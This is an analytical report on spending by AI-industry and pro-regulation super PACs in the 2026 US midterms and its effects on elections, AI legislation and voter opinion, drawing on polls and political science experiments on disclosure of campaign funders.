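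It is harder to tell whether they did put people off. Andrews used the money against Graham, but Republicans also lost Senate seats that year in Texas and Kansas.

### Counter-spending, data centres or a Democratic year

Counter-spending explains very little of what happened in November. Transformer's lists show no spending by Public First's super PACs in South Carolina, Montana's 1st district or North Carolina's 1st, where Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost. In Florida, where the counter-PAC spent money, the candidate backed by Leading the Future won.

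The swing to the Democrats explains much more. Leading the Future backed Republicans who lost and a Democrat, Moskowitz, who beat a Republican backed by Public First. Fox News described Montana's 1st district as "reliably Republican" in April, when Flint's main worry was his primary, but by November running as a Republican had become a handicap even there.

The crypto PAC Fairshake had no connection to data centres and faced no counter-PAC, but it still lost three of its four competitive general elections, backing a Republican in each of the three. White thinks the November results helped confirm a voter backlash against heavy spending by tech companies. That may be right, but a swing against Republicans would have produced the same three losses without any backlash.

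Ballot measures held on the day of the midterms are direct evidence that voters were angry about data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Such measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so they aren't a random sample of the country, but polls are consistent with the results. Rouhandeh reports that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI.

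This anger and the Democratic swing are hard to separate. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Newsweek gave Republicans in Congress an average of 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, so a voter angry about a data centre had a reason to vote for a Democrat. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that this anger helped Democrats win. The anger may well have contributed to Graham's defeat, since her opponent talked about data centres and the industry's committee campaigned for data centres.

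The counter-PACs can't take much credit for the anger over data centres. The ballot measures were about buildings, power and water, which weren't among the PACs' donors' stated aims. People who vote against a data centre may also support safety rules for AI models, but a legislator could satisfy them by opposing a local project and still vote for preemption.

### The industry's second thoughts

Leading the Future had become more cautious before the election. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although its network held $34 million in cash. In total, it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

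Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If the New York primary also pushed the industry to keep a lower profile, as Sledge suggests, the counter-PACs deserve some of the credit, because their spending helped turn the attack on Bores into a national story. But Leading the Future may just have preferred to save its money and help likely winners, as Fairshake often does.

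Greg Brockman dropped his second $25 million gift, partly because of the staff revolt at OpenAI, and this hurt the network more than any lost race. If the revolt was his main reason, the employees who objected to the spending kept almost as much industry money out of politics as Public First's super PACs spent on races in the whole cycle to counter it.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark applies at least as well to the pro-regulation groups, since the candidate they spent the most on lost in June.

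Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Public First's Democratic and Republican super PACs had about $1.3 million combined at the end of September, not counting whatever its nonprofit held.

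## What Congress and the states did about AI law

Donors on both sides care about the 2026 races mainly because the winners will write AI law. So far, changes in the law have not closely matched election spending. The Senate refused to override state AI laws before either the Leading the Future network or the Public First network existed. By early December 2026, after the two networks had spent about $64 million on candidates, Congress had still not overridden those laws, and states had kept passing safety laws. The industry's clearest gain came in December 2025, when New York Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act. Leading the Future had barely begun to advertise by then, and the Public First network hadn't started.

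| Date | Law and policy | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | About a month old | Does not exist |
| Late 2025 | Attempt to put preemption in the defence bill fails | Names Bores as its first target | Forms in November |
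| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Starts advertising against Bores | No advertising yet |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act after a deal to weaken it | About $120,000 spent against Bores that month | No advertising yet |
| Early March 2026 | AI bills stall in Utah and Florida | $1.95M against Bores so far | $1.6M for Foushee, $0.5M for Bores |
| 20 March 2026 | White House proposes a framework that overrides state laws | Still attacking Bores | Little new spending for Bores |
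| 4 June 2026 | House draft would freeze state laws for three years | $4.2M against Bores so far | At least $3M for Bores so far |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act narrows that override | Over $24M on primaries by the end of June | $20M by the end of June |
| September 2026 | Senators discuss a power to block unsafe models; California passes laws on AI audits | Saving most of its cash | Most of its money already spent |
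| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers | About $37.6M over the cycle | About $26.4M over the cycle |

### The vote that came before the money

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill, which could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote the ban. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a late version made $42 billion of broadband funding conditional on states agreeing not to enforce AI laws.

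The same page lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the Republican governors' letter to Congress, PBS reports, and parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove the provision. Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz on a weaker version but abandoned the deal, according to Axios (2025), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

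That margin probably overstates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who would have accepted a shorter ban had little reason to vote for one that was going to fail. But the vote shows that preemption could fail without a counter-PAC. Anyone who credits the Public First network with holding off preemption in 2026 has to explain what had changed since 2025 to make a counter-PAC necessary.

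One possible answer is that the industry had no AI super PAC either until Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Republican leaders tried to pass preemption again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. This second attempt is a useful test of whether the threat of industry money could push preemption through Congress without an established counter-PAC to oppose it, because Leading the Future was about to claim $125 million and Public First Action was only weeks old. Leading the Future had not yet beaten any candidates, though, so members may not have taken the threat very seriously.

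### California's law and the president's order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law written specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models, and it also protects employees who report serious dangers. San Francisco Public Press reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, softened it after technology lobbyists complained about early drafts. It also reported that the lobbyists then turned to New York and set up the super PAC Leading the Future, but the super PAC had launched a month before Newsom signed. Ordinary lobbying is enough to explain the changes to SB 53, without any influence from the super PAC.

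With preemption stalled in Congress, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. It exempted state laws on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws it targets stand unless a court strikes them down. The order still gave state legislators a reason to hesitate, since a new AI law might bring a federal lawsuit.

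### How New York's law got weaker

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the bill waited six months for Governor Hochul's decision. On 12 November, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and other trade groups, which had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, were pressing her to reject it. In December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta were also lobbying on the bill.

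By 11 December Hochul had sent the sponsors a redraft. It replaced their whole text with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened a veto if they refused it. The sponsors won some provisions back. The table draws on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and the revenue threshold comes from Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP.

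| Provision | Legislature's bill | Hochul's redraft | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours, including imminent threats | Within 15 days, confirmed incidents only | Within 72 hours, including incidents a company reasonably believes have happened |
| Companies covered | By the cost of the computing they use | By revenue | By revenue, above $500M |
| Unsafe models | Companies may not release them | No ban | No ban, but safety plans must include a warning |

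Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December based on this agreement. Legislators introduced the agreed changes on 6 January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and she signed them on 27 March, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The most direct evidence that election money influenced Hochul comes from one unnamed person who had read her redraft. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes this person as saying, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Leading the Future had released its first advertisement against Bores that same week, more than six months before his primary. Transformer thought the timing suggested the advertisement was partly meant for the governor. Hochul was up for re-election in 2026,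 and The American Prospect reports that the investor Ron Conway, who backs Leading the Future, had recently given to her campaign. Her office replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

Fox News reports that Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech for the rewrite. He may well be right, but that pressure included months of lobbying, and the super PAC's effect is hard to separate from it. The first advertisement appeared in the same week as the redraft, so Hochul may have decided before she saw it. She also had a ready-made alternative in SB 53, which the Democratic governor of another large state had just signed. Campaign money also gave her a reason to side with Bores, who had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her, about twice what Leading the Future's network spent against him that December.

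Leading the Future had promised to spend $100 million or more, and that threat may have mattered more than the money actually spent. But a governor who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry could have reached the same deal after hearing only from its lobbyists.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the bill, says New York legislators "stood firm" against the super PACs. The legislators did win back the 72-hour deadline, and their bill lost its ban on unsafe releases only because Governor Hochul could veto it, so if anyone gave way to the industry, she did. Bores called the result progress and said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Whatever role Leading the Future played, no counter-PAC had yet offered Hochul any protection, so the New York deal can't show whether such an offer would have made her resist the industry more.

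### Utah, Florida and the fear of the White House

The evidence that legislators gave way to a threat is better for Republican states in March 2026, but that threat came from the White House. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) describes Republican legislators who wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the Trump administration.

In Utah, the administration sent a memo attacking a bill on the risks of advanced AI partway through the legislative session. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Florida's Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights that Governor Ron DeSantis backed. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state House, refused to bring it to a vote and said he shared the White House's view on state AI laws. Perez may have reached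 that view independently, so Utah is the clearer example of the administration's influence.

Fifty Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that week to protest against officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states". One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting his bill to deny AI legal personhood. He said he would keep working on it and ask the White House for its views once it was ready. Democratic legislators had less to fear from Trump. Mary Edly-Allen, an Illinois state senator who sponsored an AI safety bill, dismissed his threat, according to Fortune (2026).

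A counter-PAC can promise to match an opponent's advertising, but it can't easily protect a Republican from a president who is popular with her primary voters. Public First Action made some effort to do so in July, when it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The money was meant for a dozen Republican members of Congress, so it didn't help Utah's state legislators.

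No prominent legislator seems to have said publicly that fear of Leading the Future made them drop an AI bill. Few would admit it, and bills that were never written out of fear would leave no record. Donors on the pro-regulation side clearly believe such fear exists. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he didn't want politicians to "feel like they can't say anything". The crypto industry's record made his worry reasonable, but most documented cases of legislators backing down in AI politics in 2026 involve the president.

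### A Republican whom both sides courted

A large pledge may buy little influence over a candidate. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a congressman running for governor of Florida. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Public First also ran advertisements for him, which cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds then announced a federal bill to regulate data centres and signalled support for the DeSantis bill that had failed in the spring.

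Leading the Future's money at least partly failed to keep Donalds on its side, if that was the aim. But Public First can't claim to have persuaded him, because its advertisements praised a position he already appeared to hold. As a candidate for governor of Florida, Donalds had other reasons to move, including DeSantis's support for regulation and public anger about data centres.

### The price of preemption rises

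Proposals in Washington to preempt state AI laws recurred in 2026, each with more federal rules attached. In its framework of 20 March, the White House called on Congress to override state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the next proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the House Democrats' AI commission declined to support. Just before the draft's release, Trump ordered voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

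The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, so voting against the draft did not necessarily mean defying Leading the Future.

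State legislators put pressure on Trahan in particular, and two from her own state, Massachusetts, raised concerns about the draft. On 16 June, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent from legislatures across the country asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). This bipartisan opposition fits the pattern of 2025, when Republican governors did much to defeat the ban.

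Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. A release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. A release on Capitol Releases says the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption during seven weeks of consultation, and that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

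These dates weigh against the claim that Leading the Future frightened Congress. Bores lost his primary on 23 June, in the middle of those seven weeks. If his defeat had deterred members of Congress from writing AI safety bills, the sponsors should have weakened or dropped the bill. Instead, six of them put their names to a version that left more room for state laws. However, a House member with an established seat may be harder to scare than a state legislator running for one.

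In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating stricter terms for a bill on the most advanced models with Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to a Reuters report based on unnamed people close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

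| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year, among others |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower override | Published safety plans, independent audits, incident reports |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Override, details unsettled | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks; government power to block models |

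This trend suits Public First's donors better than anything else in 2026. They had said they would accept preemption only for stronger safeguards, and the safeguards on offer kept growing. Brad Carson told CNBC that with a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order".

But Senate rules explain the trend more simply than campaign money does. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so after the budget bill's ban failed, supporters of preemption had to offer Democrats something. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission, told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". The 99–1 vote had already shown that disapproval. The counter-PACs may have helped members hold out for better terms, but supporters of preemption would have had to make a trade anyway.

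None of these proposals had become law by early December. The donors got bills closer to what they wanted, but some of those bills would still have taken away powers that Public First wanted states to keep.

### States add audits

State legislatures went further than they had in 2025. Illinois legislators passed a bill that builds on the laws of California and New York and would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The vote was almost unanimous, Fortune reports, and the bill was on Governor JB Pritzker's desk in mid-June. On 9 September, Newsom signed two laws setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems in California.

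These measures came after Leading the Future had promised to punish state legislators who wrote strong AI bills, and the Illinois legislature acted while the campaign against Bores was at its height. This is fairly good evidence that the threats did not deter AI legislation in general, at least in Democratic states. It is weaker evidence about the strictest proposals, because Illinois and California both relied on disclosure and auditing, and New York had already dropped its ban on releasing unsafe models. The industry's threats could have discouraged such bans without stopping milder laws.

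Neither network was the largest source of AI money in state politics. Jenkins reports that Meta's committees were ready to spend $65 million on candidates for state office, slightly more than the two networks together spent on federal races. Meta and Google also set up a $10 million committee for California legislative races. Leading the Future spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican nomination for governor of Kansas.

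Public First's super PACs spent their money on federal races, so the pro-regulation side left most state legislators without matching protection against Meta's money. Its donors were trying to preserve the states' right to regulate AI, and focusing on federal races makes some sense because one federal law could override every state's AI laws. But it means the counter-PACs deserve little credit for the laws in Illinois and California.

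### What else was pushing legislators

Public opinion moved a long way in 2026. More than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose survey. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres, and data centres angered voters more than AI did in many places. Even so, legislators had a reason to act that didn't depend on either network.

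New models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable were also alarming legislators, and senators were worried about recent cyberattacks. The roughly $20 million of candidate advertising, much of it in one Manhattan primary, probably did no more than the models to draw Congress's attention to AI safety.

By the autumn, AI companies were themselves calling for regulation. Curi says viral warnings of catastrophic risk from inside the industry made it more complicated for candidates to take AI money. Two of Anthropic's July requests, independent evaluation and a power to block dangerous models, were under discussion in the Senate within months. Anthropic could have made these requests without giving Public First Action anything, which makes it hard to credit the donation. The same is true on OpenAI's side, where a super PAC can later take credit for results that companies got by lobbying in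 their own name.

### Promises for January 2027

The people elected in November 2026 have not yet voted on AI law. The new Congress first meets on 3 January 2027, so nobody can yet tell how the candidates either network helped will act. So far they have only made promises, and most of those came from Democrats.

On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He asked for a plan "for responsible regulation" from the first day, including outside evaluation of models and measures against cyberattacks and biological risks. He also wanted the Senate to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on systems that improve themselves without human control. The ban goes well beyond the aims Anthropic listed in February.

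Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, legal liability for developers, stronger export controls and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He then lost the race for majority leader to Schumer (CBS News, 2026, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*). When Schumer tried to lead on AI in 2023, he held much of the Senate's work on it behind closed doors, which Hickok and Rotenberg call a consequential mistake. If he does the same again, access to those meetings could matter more than any super PAC.

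Axios predicted in June that the Democrats' own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main vehicle for AI law in the House. The leaders of the party's AI commission, two of whom Public First ran ads supporting, are well placed to write it. The incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised an investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department (quoted in Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). An investigation could make tighter export controls more likely, but so far he has only promised one.

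Republican leaders have instead promised to override state laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader until his party moves into the minority in January, told CNBC that doing so would be "the foundation of anything we do". Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so a bill would still need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is now possible. The most useful votes for Public First's donors in 2027 may therefore be those of a few Republican senators.

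## How voters judge candidates backed by AI money

In April 2026, the POLITICO Poll asked 2,035 American adults to choose between hypothetical candidates, each backed by a different kind of campaign group. Respondents were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies, according to POLITICO's article on the poll, reposted by Viral Trends Report as *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). The article gives no percentages for these match-ups, so the size of the gap is unknown.

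The firm that ran the poll shares the Public First network's name but is unrelated to it, so the poll did not come from a counter-PAC publishing favorable numbers about its own candidates.

The result is still less informative for the network's donors than it seems. The question described what each group wanted, and most respondents already had a view on that. Two-thirds supported either strict regulation of AI or broad principles for the industry, and 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. Someone who wants strict rules will tend to pick the candidate whose backers want them too, even if she dislikes super PACs, so her answer mostly reflects her view of AI regulation rather than her view of the money.

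Most respondents had also never heard of the groups involved. Only 9% had heard of Leading the Future and 3% of Fairshake, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. These figures may be too high, because some people tell pollsters they have heard of groups that don't exist. When asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, respondents most often named the oil and gas industry (29%). Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told POLITICO that until people realise where money comes from, "a lot of people don't judge it".

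### Polls that name the industry

Other polls in 2026 asked about money from the AI industry without mentioning what the donors wanted. Voters were much more hostile.

*AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group affiliated with the pro-regulation super PAC Guardrails Alliance. Three-quarters of the more than 3,000 likely voters surveyed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC.

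That figure probably overstates the damage by a lot. The poll's sponsor campaigns against candidates who have this kind of support. The question, as Landymore reports it, also describes something illegal, since a super PAC can't donate to a candidate. "Accepted a donation" suggests that the candidate did something for the money, but many of the candidates the AI committees helped never asked for it. Respondents also judged an imaginary candidate on one bad fact, whereas voters in a real election also know the candidate's party and opponent.

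Landymore also reports that a quarter of the respondents would see a tough enough line on AI companies and new data centres as a reason to vote for the other party's candidate. But few people ever switch parties in this way, and Kalla and Broockman's experiments found that most general-election voters stick with their party whatever campaigns tell them.

The survey's comparison between industries is more useful. Charles Blaettler, the political director of Guardrails Alliance, said AI super PACs were "more toxic with voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC". If voters tend to answer "less likely" to any question about money, that would inflate all four figures, so it can't easily explain why AI came out worst. In March, the political scientist Chris Cooper thought AI money didn't yet have AIPAC's bad reputation among progressives. Opinion may have changed by October, or voters in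 three Midwestern states may differ from progressives in North Carolina.

Between 26 October and 3 November, Hart Research surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states that vote early. 83% wanted the party's 2028 nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies, according to 박 (2026), *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구*, a Korean summary of an Axios report. Who Decides, a group that supports AI regulation, hosted the event where party officials and strategists saw the results.

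| Poll | People asked | Backer or donor in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, April 2026 | 2,035 adults | Groups wanting looser or stricter AI rules | Strong preference for the stricter group's candidate |
| Guardrails Action, reported October 2026 | Over 3,000 likely voters in three states | An AI super PAC | About 75% less likely to support the candidate |
| Hart Research, October–November 2026 | 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states | AI companies | 83% want the nominee to refuse the money |

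The 83% suggests that a Democrat running in 2028 would risk little by promising to refuse AI money. It doesn't show a special dislike of AI, because Democratic primary voters might well give a similar answer about oil companies or banks.

In a poll from the Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, voters said by 54% to 15% that the chief executives of tech companies should stay out of politics entirely. That group includes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave to Public First PAC. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, not its chief executive, but few voters would care about the difference.

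### One committee, two descriptions

The polls seem to disagree about the Public First network because more than one description fits it. Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic arm, wants stricter AI rules and gets most of its money from a nonprofit that received $40 million from an AI company. A candidate it supports would do well on POLITICO's question and badly on Guardrails Action's.

Leading the Future can also choose how to describe itself. It says it supports federal regulation, and CNBC notes that both networks back some safeguards and agree on the need to protect children online. "A group that wants one strong national AI law" would probably poll far better than "a group seeking looser regulations", and Leading the Future would say the first description is more accurate. Its opponents can reply that OpenAI's president and two AI investors funded the group.

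Journalists and watchdogs often describe both networks by their donors. Campaign Legal Center uses the term "Big AI" for a small group of companies, executives and investors that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. It counts more than $180 million in contributions from them to super PACs and dark money groups, in what it calls an open effort to elect helpful candidates. WYSU (2026) reported that "AI and tech groups" had spent more than $29 million for and against Alex Bores. Sledge wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI executives had funded the super PAC networks.

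These descriptions are mostly fair, though they leave out that the two sides want different laws. Campaign Legal Center's wording is harder to defend when applied to Anthropic's corporate gifts, because the company barred their use in elections. But a voter who hears that an AI company paid for a candidate's advertisements usually won't hear about the terms of a donation to a nonprofit.

None of these three polls gave the same voters both descriptions. Two polls about policy don't fill the gap either, because they tested how voters respond to a candidate's position on AI, not to who paid for her advertisements. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support a member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that voters said they would vote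 against candidates over the candidates' positions on AI.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle the question. Researchers would describe the same candidate to four randomly chosen groups. They would tell the first group nothing about her backers, the second that her backers want stricter AI rules, the third that an AI company funds them, and the fourth both facts. If the fourth group liked her about as much as the second did, the network's donors would have little reason to worry, but if it liked her as little as the third did, Anthropic's gifts would hurt the candidates who share its aims.

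### What people do when they learn who paid

Political scientists have run experiments on election money from interests other than AI. These experiments are better evidence than the polls in one respect, because they don't ask people to predict their own reactions. The researchers show everyone the same advertisement, tell some people more than others about its sponsor, and compare how the groups rate the candidates.

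In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) showed participants a real attack ad that an interest group had aired before the 2010 midterms. They varied how much participants learned about the group's donors, and in what form. Participants who knew more about the financial interests behind the ad tended to discount it.

In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky ran three experiments that varied only the sponsor of a negative advertisement. Voters usually punish a candidate somewhat for attacking her opponent. They punished her less if her party ran the attack, and less still if an outside group did. The researchers think the most likely reason is that many voters don't connect a candidate with advertisements that others run to help her.

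Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* that an advertisement from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate, but telling people about the group's donors removed this advantage. Groups funded by ordinary people giving small sums did no better than groups with large donors.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations*, Dowling and Miller (2016) studied money given directly to candidates. They found that people think less of a candidate who relies on interest groups for money than of one who relies on individual donors.

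The AI committees are well placed to benefit from being unknown. Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC all have names that reveal nothing about AI. Federal law requires an advertisement to name the committee that paid for it, but that name doesn't tell viewers where the committee got its money. Anyone who looks up Jobs and Democracy PAC's largest donor will find only Public First Action. This probably protects the network's candidates from some of the discounting that Ridout and colleagues found. It also lets opponents accuse them of taking help from dark money, a charge that is harder to make about Leading the Future's super PACs.

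Guardrails Alliance has presented its broader donor base as an alternative to both networks. Its donors may have good reasons to prefer a broader base, but the experiment's finding about small donors gives them little reason to expect that voters will find the group's advertisements more convincing.

These results may not fully apply to the AI races. Two of the experiments used attack advertisements, but the AI committees spent most of their money supporting candidates. Participants also learned about the donors from researchers with no stake in the election, while voters are more likely to learn about them from a candidate's opponent, whom they may not trust. Voters also have weeks to forget what they learned before they vote.

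### A penalty that few voters apply

An example with mostly invented numbers shows why candidates can accept unpopular help and still win. Suppose an AI committee's advertisements gain a candidate 3 percentage points, but she loses 10 points among voters who know about the committee's help and none among the rest. Her total loss is 10 points multiplied by the share of voters who know, so she comes out ahead if fewer than 30 percent of them do.

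| Invented case | Voters who know | Loss from the link | Gain from the advertisements | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness as in the April poll | 9% | 0.9 points | 3 points | +2.1 points |
| An opponent mentions the link in debates and the press covers it | 30% | 3 points | 3 points | 0 |
| An opponent advertises the link heavily | 60% | 6 points | 3 points | −3 points |

At the level of awareness that POLITICO found for Leading the Future, a large penalty takes less than one point from the candidate. Even that overstates her loss, because someone who has heard of the group may not know whom it supports. The support hurts her on balance only after more than 30% of voters have learned of it.

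A loss of 0.9 points can still decide a very close race. If all the voters a candidate lost went to her opponent, the margin would shift by 1.8 points. Valerie Foushee won her primary by one point after her opponent, Nida Allam, ran ads just before the vote attacking her link to AI money.

For a candidate backed by the Public First network, the loss might be smaller if voters also learned what the network wants. Suppose people who hear that her backers want stricter AI rules become 5 points more likely to support her. If 30% of voters knew about both the AI money and the network's goal, and the two effects added up, she would lose 1.5 points instead of 3. But the effects may not add up, because voters could decide that an AI company asking for strict rules must have a hidden motive. In that case, learning the network's goal would not help her.

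### Opponents who advertise the link

Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told POLITICO that his party's best approach to AI and crypto money was "to make their spending an issue". Many Democrats tried something similar in the autumn. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran ads about what it calls tech accountability. Democrats ran these ads in 125 races and Republicans in 28. By its count, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

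Tech Oversight cites estimates that campaigns spent about $60 million this way, roughly what the two AI networks spent on candidates over the whole cycle. It argues that campaigns test a message carefully before paying to air it, so the fact that over 130 campaigns chose this one is evidence that it works. This is reasonable, though campaigns also copy one another. Tech Oversight also wants politicians to take on the industry, so it has a reason to make the trend look large.

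Most of these advertisements weren't about AI super PACs. Tech Oversight found them by searching for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", and their most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. A few attacked candidates over their funding. One in North Carolina's 1st district criticised the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support, and in the Texas Senate race the Democrat James Talarico attacked Ken Paxton over his donations from the tech industry.

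Buckhout lost by about three points. In the invented example, either a heavy advertising campaign about a candidate's backers or the national swing to the Democrats would be enough to explain a loss that size.

Help from the pro-regulation side may give a candidate little protection from attacks for favoring tech companies. Pete Ricketts had such help and won in Nebraska, but an advertisement there still attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

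Guardrails Alliance tried to make Leading the Future's support a liability for candidates. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the committee would spend $1.2 million on online and streaming ads against three House candidates backed by Leading the Future. They were Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California, who faced a democratic socialist. Flint lost by nearly six points, a wider margin than most estimates of advertising's effect would attribute to a share of the $1.2 million.

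If few voters know who paid for an advertisement, telling them should reduce its effect, as it did in the disclosure experiments. This might also cost less than running an equal volume of advertising for the opponent. But the method works equally well against the Public First network, because a rival can reduce the effect of Jobs and Democracy PAC's advertisements by naming Anthropic.

Disclosure matters most when an industry's advertisements are about something other than the industry. A campaigner quoted by Common Dreams advised pointing out "what is really going on" when Leading the Future funds an advertisement about housing or jobs. The same advice would apply to the Public First network if its advertisements avoided AI.

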